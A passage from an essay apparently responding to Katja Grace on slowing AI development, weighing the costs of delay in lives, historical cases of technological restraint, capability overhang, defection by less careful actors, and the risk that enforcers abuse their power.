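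That is about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only them, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. People who think the danger is around 10% and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, because the risk would fall by 1 point. If the danger is 1%, the same work would lower it by only 0.1 points, which doesn't justify the delay unless future generations are also given weight. The calculation is crude, since cures need trials and factories as well as ideas, and a slowdown could exempt medical systems. Still, it shows that someone can oppose a pause out of concern for human life.

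The history of restraint supports part of this worry. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace cites the ban as evidence that societies often hold back valuable technologies. It also shows that they can do so for decades and cause terrible harm, with few people noticing.

Delay may also improve safety less than its supporters hope. Some of the people Grace responds to think safety research works best on systems close to the dangerous ones, so waiting for years before then would achieve little. Others expect that progress held back now would arrive later in a rush. If a halt stopped training but chips and methods kept accumulating, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended, which might be harder to manage than steady improvement.

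Another objection is that restraint favours people with fewer scruples. A call to slow down will mostly persuade careful companies and countries that tolerate public protest, while the rest carry on developing AI. Grace's essay attributes a version of this argument to the writer Scott Alexander. It is a strong objection to abstention but a weaker one to mutual restraint, which also binds the careless if it works. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that it may not. Grace replies that if China is the only reason America won't stop, China is in an excellent position to propose that both stop. Nothing China's officials said in 2026 suggests that they share this view.

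Finally, somebody has to enforce a limit, and that gives them power over everyone else. The laboratories allowed to continue under supervision might gain a monopoly like the one the five recognised nuclear powers tried to keep under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcers can also exceed their mandate, as the kosher-phone committee did when it blocked support centres for victims of abuse. An AI inspectorate would have far more to gain from abusing its position than that committee did, so anyone who proposes one needs to say who would oversee it.
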